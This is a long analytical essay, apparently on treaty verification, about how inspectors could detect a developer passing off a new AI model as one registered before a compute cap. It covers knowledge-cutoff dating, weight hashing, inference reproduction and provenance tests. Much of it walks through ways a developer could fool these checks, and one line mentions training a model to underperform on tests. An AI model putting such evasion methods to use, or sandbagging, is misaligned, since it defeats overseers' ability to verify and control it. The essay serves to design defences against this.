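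A model's answers may also leave out information it learned in training. Grok-4 refused 6.5 percent of questions about events before its cutoff and 77 percent of those after it, because developers train models to decline questions about recent events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that said it had no information from November 2023 onward. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was in November 2023, it gave information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November, which had become public knowledge only a week earlier. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore tests models' knowledge of dated facts separately from their statements about that knowledge. Inspectors should also test the two separately, and multiple-choice questions help because they leave less room for refusal.

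### Models that know too little

Larkfield's best defence against such questions is to leave recent text out of the training data. Researchers who build "vintage" models have shown that this can work over much longer periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on books, newspapers, patents and other English texts from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was built from texts published between 1700 and 1913. It also lists several similar projects.

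| Model | Weights | Training text | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several dates, 1913–1946 |
| Largest models by Kelly and colleagues | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Each year, 2013–2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens each | Each year, 2013–2024 |

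All of these models are at most a few years old, so an inspector who dated TypewriterLM by its knowledge would be wrong by more than a century.

Facts from after a model's intended cutoff date can still get into its training data. An early version of talkie could give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the published version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of reports on American mineral resources. The library catalogue dated every volume to 1882, the year the series began. Facts about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had reached an earlier version of the model in a similar way, through a congressional journal that began in 1789.

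Such leaks are rare and hard to find. Luo and colleagues asked their models about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and a true detail not in the question. The best version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for about one of the 1,168 events after 1913, but also for only 6.2 percent of the 576 earlier events, which it was supposed to know. A weak model's failure to recall an event is therefore very poor evidence that the event was missing from its data.

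Larkfield would have an easier job than the historians because it doesn't have to trust a library's dates. A snapshot it saved in October 2027 cannot contain anything from 2028. Its mistakes would more likely come from post-training, because developers often use examples written by people or other AI models, and those examples might include recent information.

Researchers can also reduce that risk. For a model limited to 1999, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) filters out any conversation that needs later knowledge. Yan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, to write questions and answers even for their 2013 model. The questions and answers could use only words from a source document of the right period, plus common words such as conjunctions and pronouns, and a program rejected everything else.

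Leaving out recent data also reduces a model's ability surprisingly little. Across seven standard tests, the 2013 version of DatedGPT averaged 39.4 percent and the 2024 version 41.8 percent. Kelly and colleagues' largest model averaged 58.1 percent on a different set of tests, well below the 69.2 percent of Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of the same size. They attribute most of the gap between dated and ordinary models to scale rather than to the missing years. These are small models, but Larkfield would need to leave out less than one year of text, compared with the eleven years separating the two DatedGPT versions.

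An easier disguise is to tell a finished model to act as if it were older. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests such instructions on 900 historical events, asking models to deny any that happened after a chosen year. Such an instruction might fool a customer, but inspectors who have the weights can run the model without it.

### Style, design and number formats

Training on text written by newer AI models could reveal that a model's claimed date is false, even if the text mentioned no recent events. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during post-training, and an early version of talkie wrote in listicles, a habit it is very unlikely to have learned from the books of 1930. If Heron had learned from a chatbot launched in May 2028, it might repeat that chatbot's characteristic phrases or even introduce itself by the chatbot's name. Levine and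 colleagues treat the effect as a nuisance and do not test it as a way to date models. Dating a model this way would be hard with a gap of only ten months, because chatbots from neighbouring years have similar styles and people copy them.

A model's design can also show that it was trained later than its knowledge suggests. TypewriterLM's knowledge stops in 1913, but its weights have a layout called grouped-query attention, which researchers published in 2023. An inspector can see this layout from the shapes of the weight tables. None of the studies of knowledge cutoffs described above uses design as a clue, and it is weaker evidence against a leading laboratory, because such companies keep many of their methods secret. Larkfield could truthfully say that it had used a technique in 2027 that somebody else published in 2028. Design is a better clue when a method depends on a product with a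 known launch date.

The number format of a model's weights seems more likely to show when somebody last saved the file than when anybody trained the model, though the studies above don't test this clue either. New chips often handle formats that older ones do not, so a format can suggest a date. Suppose Heron's weights were in a format that first appeared on a chip sold in 2028. Larkfield could reply that it had trained Heron in an older format and converted the file later without any new training, as developers often do to make models cheaper to run. Larkfield could also convert a new model into an old format.

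### Testing for one particular text

To check a data list, inspectors may want to know whether a model trained on a specific document. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a common test, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in the text. An unfamiliar document usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities. If the model has trained on the document, even the least likely words should have higher probabilities.

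These tests are unreliable on large models. When Duan and colleagues tried several of them in 2024 on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, most barely beat guessing. A large model is typically trained on each document only once or a few times among billions, so one document leaves little trace. Some earlier successes came from comparing older texts in the training data with newer texts outside it, so a test could succeed just by detecting when a text was written. *Reading or Remembering?* acknowledges a similar problem in its own tests.

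Recognising the period a model's training data comes from helps to date the model, even if inspectors can't identify individual documents. Averages over many documents are also much more stable than a result for one. Cheng and colleagues found the same effective cutoffs with 100 Wikipedia articles as with 5,000. So inspectors could not say with confidence whether Heron was trained on a certain newspaper report from May 2028, but they might well detect that it was trained on many newspapers from that month. The memorisation tests on checkpoints are more sensitive, but they require the developer's full transcript.

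Programming problems with known publication dates offer a similar check. *Reading or Remembering?* cites research that used such problems to find signs that GPT models had seen solutions during training. If Heron solved most problems published up to June 2028 but far fewer equally difficult ones from later months, its training data probably ended around that June.

### Scores that are too high for their date

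Heron might also be suspiciously capable for its claimed date. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, and by September 2026 the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Dividing a model's lead over the best public model of its claimed date by 14 gives the number of years it is ahead of the trend. If the best public model on 1 November 2027 scored 190 and Heron scored 204, Heron would be a year ahead.

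Heron is ten months newer than Larkfield claims. If it matched the best models of September 2028, and progress had continued at the same rate, it would score about 12 points above the best public model of November 2027.

A lead of that size can have innocent explanations. The index covers models that outsiders can test, and laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. If Larkfield's internal models were usually six months ahead of the public ones, that would account for 7 of the 12 points.

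Progress also comes in jumps, which the yearly figure averages out. One new training method can put a model far above the trend. Better post-training could do this without any extra pre-training, as the differing scores of the Claude Sonnet versions suggest.

Better software can also raise an old model's score by giving it more time to work or more useful tools. Inspectors should test Heron and some well-documented models from 2027 with the same software and tools, rather than compare Heron's new score with figures published a year earlier.

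A modest score would not clear Heron, since Larkfield could have kept to older methods or trained it to do badly on tests.

A high score is a good reason to investigate because an innocent explanation would leave evidence that inspectors can check. If Larkfield had discovered a much better method in the autumn of 2027, its staff should have notes and small experiments from that time, and its next models should show the same improvement. If Heron was a year ahead of competitors' models but everything else Larkfield trained that autumn was level with them, inspectors should ask to see what Larkfield's chips were doing in the summer of 2028.

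## Whether the model in use is the one that was registered

If Plover is on the register, Larkfield can sell Heron by using it to answer customers and calling it Plover, which is easier than arguing about Heron's age. The register entry would be genuine, just as a Hong Kong trader could hold a valid ivory licence and sell a new carving under it. Inspectors therefore have to check which model Larkfield is using.

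Honest developers often don't run the exact file they registered, which complicates this check. Larkfield deposited Plover's pre-trained weights on 10 December 2027, finished post-training on 20 January, and may since have compressed the result to make it cheaper to run.

### Three ways to be the same model

Two models can match in a strict sense or in looser ones:

- **Exact identity:** the two files contain the same bytes, so their hashes match.
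- **Functional identity:** the developer has converted or compressed the registered model without training it further. The bytes differ, but the model behaves almost the same.
- **Descent:** the developer started from the registered weights and changed them, usually by more training. The result is a derived model.

Even a harmless conversion changes the hash. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, 0.5 and 1.5. Two common formats, bfloat16 and float16, can both store these numbers exactly, but they use different bytes. A toy hash multiplies the four bytes by 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the results and keeps the last two digits:

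| Format | Bytes for 0.5 | Bytes for 1.5 | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 63, 0 | 63, 192 | 20 |
| float16 | 56, 0 | 62, 0 | 42 |

Compression changes the numbers too. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible codes for each weight, so it has to round most of them.

To check a conversion, an inspector can run the developer's conversion program on the registered file and hash the output, which avoids having to judge how similar two models are. If that hash matches the hash of the file in use, the developer has not trained the model in between, and the register can list the second hash beside the first. Some compression programs adjust themselves to sample text, so the developer would also have to supply that text. This procedure is inferred from how conversion works and does not come from a draft treaty.

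### Checking the weights inside the chip

A matching file on Larkfield's disk does not show which model is serving customers. Some modern chips can help because they have a protected mode that measures the software and data loaded into them and signs the result. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

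Protected hardware has two main weaknesses. Current versions generally cannot handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory, and the inspector has to trust the chip's designer and whoever manages its secret keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using protected hardware to confirm that a developer deploys the same code and weights that evaluators tested, but warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Rival governments would probably want a second method that doesn't depend on either side's chips.

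### Repeating a sample of the answers

Inspectors could instead take some of the answers that customers received, run the registered weights on the same questions, and compare the results. But the answers may differ even if the registered model produced both, because of the same rounding differences that affect re-run training. In one experiment, researchers gave a large Qwen model the same input 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

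Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to tolerate these differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and outputs the token with the highest total. If the inspector knows the seed that generated the noise, only small calculation differences should separate the two runs. Each token's error is

error = inspector's highest total − inspector's total for the token the customer received.

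Suppose the inspector's totals are 2.2 for "lake", 2.1 for "river" and −3 for "piano". If the customer received "lake", the error is 0. "River" gives an error of 0.1, which rounding might explain, but "piano" gives 5.2. The inspector averages the errors over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The test could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, even at thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of honest samples. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

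These changes are much smaller than replacing Plover with Heron, so a swap should be easier to catch, although the main experiments did not include one. For the largest model, one widely used program, even when run honestly, differed from the reference about as much as the compressed-memory version did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main results. A treaty would have to specify which programs count as running the same model.

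The shared seed also prevents a form of cheating that some other tests allow. Those tests compare the model's internal signals instead of its choice of words, so Larkfield could pass them by having Heron write an answer, then running the text through Plover and recording Plover's signals. With a fixed seed, Larkfield could pass only if Plover generated nearly every word itself.

### Making the calculation repeat exactly

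At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an inspector who checked 1,000 samples a day would wrongly flag about ten. Reproducing the model's output exactly would avoid these false alarms. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced most of the apparent randomness to settings that a developer can record: the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the chips share the work, and how many requests they process together. With these settings fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except when they used a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes calculating them.

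Most of these settings stay the same from one answer to the next, so the only extra record is the number of requests for each calculation step. The inspector doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the exact results of several Nvidia chips, mostly for individual parts of a model with 4 billion weights.

Cryptographic proofs would let inspectors check an answer without seeing the weights, but they are still slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that registers a commitment to the weights, divides the calculation into chunks and proves a sample of them. For Llama-2-70B, registration took 5.4 hours and a single recorded inference took another 13.9 hours, most of it spent on the calculation rather than the proof. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. The system proved 5 of 163 chunks. If a cheat confined the false calculation to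 one chunk, a random sample of five would catch it only about 3 percent of the time. Here too, repeated runs did not always match, with 16 of 20 agreeing token for token.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces a proof in milliseconds by checking even less of the calculation. The company commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The checker picks one output at random and confirms that it follows from the numbers feeding into it, then picks one of those numbers and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this always caught a model that behaved very differently. The method is not designed to catch a slightly altered model, and it reveals some information about the weights.

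### Allowing only listed models to run

Checking the service sold as Plover would not stop Larkfield from running Heron under another name or using it internally. One example rule in Cankaya's working paper for rival states would therefore require approval for every model before anyone uses it, even inside the company. Under a compute cap, the approved list would contain the grandfathered models and the lawful new ones. Inspectors would pick random records from the network taps, and for each one Larkfield would have to name a listed model that reproduces it.

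A developer that wants to cheat in secret has to escape every check. But inspectors need to avoid treating every fault as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending in a finding of either a technical error or deliberate cheating.

### Testing whether one model came from another

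If Larkfield says it is running an updated Plover, inspectors can no longer check the model by reproducing its answers with the registered weights, because an updated model should answer differently. They must instead find out whether the new weights came from the registered ones.

The most direct tests compare the models' weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If a developer trains two models from separate random starts, there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. When one model is derived from another, its units usually stay in the same order.

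*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a test that matches each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether the matches fall in the same order. With five units, two unrelated models would match in perfect order once in 120 times. With thousands of units, that is practically impossible. The test gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well. An inspector who links two models whenever the p-value is below 0.01 will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a hundred, and can choose a much stricter threshold.

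Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design and found all 69 related pairs. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not identify them as related.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a faster tool that reads a few hundred megabytes of a model instead of the whole file. In its main test, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models. It also raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs, although a tool with a 1 percent false alarm rate would do the same about a third of the time. The tool had trouble telling whether a model was functionally identical to its parent or only descended from it. It labelled one lightly retrained model a compressed copy, and a heavily compressed copy can look retrained.

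A public dispute prompted their work. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a similarity of 0.927 between models from Huawei and Alibaba, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Treaty inspectors would need agreed comparison scores and access to both models before such a dispute began.

Other tests need only a model's answers or the probabilities it gives to words. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the effect that Choi and colleagues measured in checkpoints, where a model's memory of training text fades. If the suspect model predicts text from late in Plover's training unusually well, and earlier text less well, it probably came from Plover. The effect is tiny but becomes clear over enough text. The test also suggested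 that one published Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data from the one its developers named.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) looks for unusually similar outputs. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes.

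| Test | Access needed | Tested on | Related models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 210 pairs | All 69 | Inspector chooses the rate |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | 120 pairs | All 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Original's training text in order, suspect's word probabilities | More than 40 derived models | All but six with p-values of about 10^-8 or less | Inspector chooses the rate |
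| Nikolić and colleagues | Outputs only | More than 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Original's word scores, suspect's answers | 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% |

The last two results are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the method of Nikolić and colleagues on their own 770 pairs, it found only 19.4 percent of the related pairs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, largely because many of the models received questions in different formats.

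### When the developer wants the models to match

Researchers designed these tests mainly to catch people who hide where a model came from. Larkfield would instead want Heron to pass as a descendant of Plover. None of these papers examines that kind of fraud, so the following points are inferences from how the tests work.

If Heron and Plover had the same design, Larkfield could rearrange Heron's units to put each in the same position as its closest match in Plover. Heron's answers would not change, but the basic test by Zhu and colleagues would indicate that the models were related. Their second, more robust test should resist this trick. It matches the units twice, using two different internal signals, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Rearranging the units does not affect that agreement.

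Larkfield could also start Heron's training from Plover's weights. The tests would then correctly find that Heron descends from Plover, however much training followed. Zhu and colleagues identified one related model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5 percent as many as the original model was trained on. If the test worked equally well on Plover, Larkfield could add 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and still pass, which is more than a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP of later training that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows.

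A more sensitive comparison can show roughly how far a model has moved. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 pairs and found that most existing tests scored close to 1 for any related pair. Their own measure looks for rotation in the main directions of the weights:

| Original model | Later training | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% of a small instruction dataset | 0.976 |
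| Llama-3.1-8B | All of that dataset | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Developer's own post-training | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Developer's own post-training | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B | Developer's own post-training | 0.208 |

A low score is a good reason to ask what a developer did, but inspectors cannot convert it into FLOP. Chen and colleagues also found that different training methods moved the weights by different amounts, even with the same starting model and data, so a developer could choose a method that moved them very little.

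To enforce the limit, inspectors would need the transcript of the update. Unlike Plover's original training, an update of 10^23 FLOP is small enough to repeat in full. A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation could repeat it in about three days. Reinforcement learning would still be harder to check, because inspectors would have to confirm that the recorded attempts at each task came from the model.

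The limit also has to apply to the total compute of all updates. Otherwise Larkfield could make 500 updates of 10^23 FLOP each and use as much compute on Plover as it used on Heron.

Merging models is another way around the cap. Developers can average the weights of related models with almost no computing, so Larkfield could secretly train one copy of Plover far beyond the limit and blend it into the registered version. Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the proportions in such a blend. For one published mixture of 36, 34 and 30 percent, they recovered 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. But their method needs a list of the models that might have been merged, and Larkfield would leave the secret one off. The compute count should therefore include the later training of every model in the blend.

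### Learning from an old model's answers

A developer can also train a new model on an old model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model may pick up the old one's tendencies and mistakes without sharing any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues treat such a model as independent, while Zhang and colleagues count it as related. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect the link.

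Under a compute cap, a distilled model counts as new because somebody trained it from scratch after the cutoff. If inspectors relied on answers alone, Larkfield could train Heron partly on Plover's answers and use the resemblance to claim the exemption. Tests that use only answers can help inspectors choose which models to investigate, but a developer who claims descent should have to let them compare the weights. Failing an answers-only test does not prove fraud, since the method of Zhang and colleagues missed about one in eight related pairs.

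### How much change to allow

A treaty could avoid most of these problems by exempting only the exact bytes on the register and conversions that inspectors have repeated. This rule leaves little to dispute and prevents developers from making old models much more capable through later training. The draft's 10^23 FLOP is only a third of one percent of Plover's original compute, but good post-training can greatly improve a model.

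The drawback is that nobody could repair an old model, even to stop it from helping with weapons. Larkfield could add a filter around Plover, but people might find a way past it, and the exemption could last for decades. A rule based on descent would allow the repair, but inspectors would have to judge whether the new model came from the old one and whether the developer had counted all the later training.

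It would be better to keep the register as a list of exact hashes but add the hashes of approved updates. Larkfield would submit the updated weights and the transcript, and inspectors would repeat the training from the registered version. The new hash would then be added to the register, and the compute subtracted from Plover's remaining allowance. Inspectors would still need expertise to check the update, but anyone could tell whether a particular file was lawful.

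Developers could put urgent repairs into use while inspectors finished their work. A developer might pass off an illegal model as a repair and run it for a few days, but that risk seems acceptable if the model stays on monitored computers and inspectors can have it switched off. Developers should have to wait for approval before publishing updated weights, because they cannot recall published copies.

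## Who must prove the date, and what happens to late claims

After the register closes, some developers will claim to have an old model they never listed. Larkfield's first story about Heron, that it finished the model in November 2027 and hadn't got round to releasing it, was one such claim. Other late claims will be true. The evidence will often be too thin to tell true claims from false ones, so a treaty has to decide in advance who loses when nobody can prove the date.

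### Three rules for an unlisted model

A treaty could treat an unlisted model as new without exception, presume it is new unless the developer proves otherwise, or presume it is old unless an authority proves otherwise. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not specify which rule applies, so the case for each is inferred from the evidence that developers and inspectors are likely to have.

The argument for refusing every late claim has four steps:

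1. Before the cutoff, any developer could register a model by depositing a hash, which costs almost nothing and reveals almost nothing.
2. After the cutoff, inspectors often cannot tell an unlisted old model from a backdated one.
3. Accepting one backdated model would do more harm than losing several honest ones.
4. The loss should therefore fall on developers who skipped a cheap precaution.

People will disagree most about how many legitimate models are worth losing. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction and would presumably accept losing many. They note that others may support a halt for different reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment, and those people might accept losing far fewer.

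A cheap precaution also doesn't help a small developer who never heard of the deadline. Such developers should be rare at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A training run of that size needs about 700,000 hours on one H100 at 40 percent utilisation, or $1.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A company that spends that much on one model should know the law. If the limit later fell to 10^23 FLOP, the cost would be $140,000, and the rule would start to cover university groups and small firms. Cloud companies know who rents that many chips, so a treaty could make them warn those customers.

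Presuming that an unlisted model is new, but hearing evidence, would be kinder to honest latecomers:

1. Some developers will miss the deadline through no fault of their own.
2. Some of them will have outside evidence as good as a register entry, such as a copy of the weights that a university downloaded in November 2027.
3. The developer knows the model's history and can find this evidence more easily than inspectors can.
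4. The developer should therefore get a hearing, but should have to prove the date.

The safest version of this rule would accept only evidence that the developer could not have made or altered. Good outside evidence mostly exists for published models, whose age hardly anyone would dispute. If a fire destroyed the logs of a secret model, its developer's claim would fail even if it were true. But if the panel made allowances for lost records, it would soon receive many false claims that records had been lost.

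The argument for presuming that a model is old starts from fairness to its owner:

1. Governments should not take away property unless they can show that the owner broke the law.
2. Training above the cap takes a large cluster, and inspectors are watching the large clusters.
3. Most unlisted models are therefore probably old, and the authority has the records that could expose a new one.
4. The authority should therefore have to prove that the model is new.

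This works only if the monitoring has no gaps. If inspectors missed a cluster, they have no record of what it trained, and the presumption protects the developer who hid it. Larkfield would also gain by deleting its logs from the summer of 2028, since the authority would have to make its case without them. The concern about property is reasonable, but a treaty could meet it by setting different burdens of proof for the model and for the people. Larkfield would lose Heron unless it proved the date, but a prosecutor would have to prove that someone had lied before that person could be imprisoned.

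Military models cause difficulties under every rule because a government may not want rivals to know that they exist. It could deposit one root hash without saying how many models the hash covered, or whether it covered any, and reveal the relevant part only if it later wanted the exemption. A state that refused even this would have to hide its model or give it up. If the treaty instead presumed that unlisted models were old, the state could claim that any model discovered was an old one it had kept secret for security reasons.

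Any rule that allows late claims can also reward delay. A developer that registers in December 2027 has to show inspectors the model while its staff remember the run and its suppliers still have their records. A developer that comes forward in 2031 can say that the records are gone, and by then it will know which tests inspectors use. If it may run the model while the case is being decided, it also earns money from every postponement. A treaty could reduce these rewards by accepting late claims for only a few months and keeping the model switched off until the developer wins.

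### The closed register of machine guns

US gun law has refused late registrations since 1968. The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxed machine guns, silencers and certain other weapons, and required a national register of them. In 1968 Congress gave people with unregistered weapons 30 days, ending on 1 December, to register them without penalty. After that, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007), owners could no longer register such a weapon and had to surrender it. A later law barred civilians from having any machine gun not lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986. Owners may still sell registered machine guns from before that date with approval from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which keeps the register.

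Under these rules, proving an unregistered gun's age does not make it legal to own. A family that finds a wartime machine gun in the attic cannot register it, even if its date is certain. vLex's *United States v. Dodson* describes a defendant who argued that auto sears, parts that can make a rifle fire continuously, needed no registration if they were made before 1981. The trial court held that their date of manufacture was irrelevant. In *Viriyapanthu v. Brandon* (2017), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the exemption for old guns did not cover a man with pieces of an M-16 rifle, because the gun was not registered to him and could not be.

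Another American gun law does depend on age. It bars people with serious convictions from having firearms, but does not count guns made before 1899 as firearms. In *United States v. Benamor* (2019, via Justia), the court treated a gun's antique status as an affirmative defence, so the accused has to raise it and offer evidence. Benamor had not disputed the government's evidence that his gun could not have been made before 1915.

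Some judges have found the closed register unfair. Wendell Ardoin was a dealer whose partner had converted weapons into machine guns in 1989. A jury convicted him of offences that included failing to register the guns, although ATF no longer accepted such registrations. The Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Ardoin* (1994), reasoning that he could have obeyed the law by not having the guns. Judge Wiener dissented, calling it fundamentally unfair to convict people under laws they cannot comply with, and two other federal courts had already taken a similar view. The owner of an unlisted AI model that really was trained before the cap would have a better complaint than Ardoin, whose guns were new, because training the model was legal at the time. But the owner could still comply by deleting it.

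The gun register also contains many mistakes. In the Inspector General's survey, 139 of 299 ATF inspectors said they always or usually found a mismatch between the register and a dealer's stock. Of them, 133 said the register was always or usually at fault, while six usually blamed the dealer. Clerks abbreviated the same calibre in different ways, and the software sometimes split one gun's record in two.

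Even so, the auditors found no case in which these errors had led to a wrongful seizure or prosecution. One likely reason is that when an agent is investigating a crime, specialists search by hand under every variation of a name or number, whereas dealers' stock lists come straight from a flawed program. Owners also have to keep their approved forms, and most mismatches are resolved once a dealer produces the paperwork, though about a quarter need further research. But Folloder complains in *Small Arms Review* that ATF vouched for the register's accuracy in court for most of the register's history, and that recent events have proved it less accurate than people had reasonably expected.

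A register of models would be much smaller, but its staff could still lose an entry. A developer with a signed receipt from before the deadline should be able to get the mistake corrected even under the strictest rule, because it registered on time.

Closing the list did not stop fraud. George Clark, a licensed manufacturer, built new machine guns and attached serial numbers cut from registered ones. Randolph Rodman sold them at a profit, and ATF approved the transfers because nothing on the forms showed the guns were new (Willamette Law Online, *United States v. Rodman*, 2015). Larkfield could not move Plover's hash to Heron in the same way.

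The register's legal basis also mattered. In August 2026 a Texas judge struck down the registration rules for silencers and short-barrelled guns because Congress had abolished the $200 tax on those items (Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). In October, ATF (2026) stopped enforcing those rules nationwide. It still fully enforces registration for machine guns, which Congress continues to tax. A treaty would do better to base its register directly on the compute cap than on a fee that a later government might drop.

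### How many of the accused are honest

Suppose a treaty allows late claims, and developers make 60, of which 6 are false. Inspectors have a test that catches 90 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how well any test detects backdating. The test would flag 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 false claims and 0.05 × 54 = 2.7 true ones, or about 8 in all. A third of the flagged claims would therefore be true, even though the test flags only 5 percent of true claims.

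The result gets worse as false claims become rarer:

| False claims among the 60 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 6 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 77% |

If a treaty discourages lying, most of the developers accused under it will therefore be honest, unless there are further checks before anyone is accused. A second test with the same error rates would cut the number of wrongly flagged models from 2.7 to about 0.1, but it would also let through about 1.1 of the 6 false claims instead of 0.6. It would help this much only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on Larkfield's logs.

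On the same numbers, if the treaty presumed that every unlisted model was old unless the test flagged it, 2.7 honest developers would lose their models and 0.6 backdated models would get through. A strict rule that refused all 60 claims would stop every backdated model, but 54 honest developers would lose theirs. Compared with the first rule, about 86 more honest developers would lose their models for each additional backdated model stopped, which seems far too many.

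But a 90 percent chance of catching someone who has prepared for the test is very optimistic. If the test caught only 10 percent of false claims, the ratio would fall to between 9 and 10 honest models for each backdated one. A lenient rule would probably also attract more than six false claims, which would lower the ratio further.

### Making the lie too risky

Some parties will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Cankaya borrows this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a party a covert adversary. It has no reason to cheat when

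chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Larkfield fits the description, because a false date is worthless once people know it is false. Suppose Heron would bring in $2 billion. If Larkfield has a 90 percent chance of being found out, the penalty has to exceed $2.2 billion to deter a false claim. At a 10 percent chance, it has to exceed $20 billion, which may be more than Larkfield owns. If the only penalty is having to stop using Heron, Larkfield risks little more than the cost of training.

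Detection can come years later. If Larkfield has a 20 percent chance of being caught each year, it has a 67 percent chance of being caught within five years. Late detection helps less if Heron earns most of its money in the first year, so the penalty should include what the model has already earned.

Cankaya warns that a cheat can practise on a replica of the inspectors' equipment and then use only the attacks that work reliably. Larkfield could likewise ask Heron the inspectors' published questions before making its claim. The formula also doesn't help against a government willing to break the treaty openly, or one that values a model more than anything other countries could take away.

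Whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection more cheaply than new equipment. If 100 people know that Heron is new, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is just under 10 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues share loyalties and fears. Rewards and legal protection would make reporting more likely. They would also attract some false reports, for instance from competitors, so a tip should lead to an inquiry rather than be treated as proof.

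Having an unregistered machine gun can bring ten years in prison and a fine of $250,000. A similar prison term might worry Larkfield's managers, but a fine that size would have little effect on the company. A treaty could require Larkfield to delete Heron and pay back what Heron earned. It could also take away the exemption for Larkfield's other old models or the company's access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions and visa bans against countries that will not cooperate, and disrupting dangerous projects if necessary.

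It would also make sense to punish the false statement itself. In *Rodman*, the court held that an agreement to give the agency inaccurate information was enough for a conviction, without proof of any other harm to the agency. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove that Larkfield forged a log than to prove when it trained Heron.

### From a failed check to a verdict

A failed check may be only a technical fault. Cankaya points out that detection is much less useful if a cheat can explain away every mismatch as a malfunction. But if inspectors never accept that explanation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya's example of this danger is the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

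Testing the system in advance would show how often an honest operator's equipment fails checks. If it fails one check in a thousand and Larkfield's fails ten in a thousand, chance alone would produce a result that bad only about once in ten million tries. The cause could still be one faulty machine, so inspectors have to check for that.

Cankaya leaves open the details of the staged inquiry. For a disputed date, the stages might look like this:

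| Time limit | What inspectors do | What could end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
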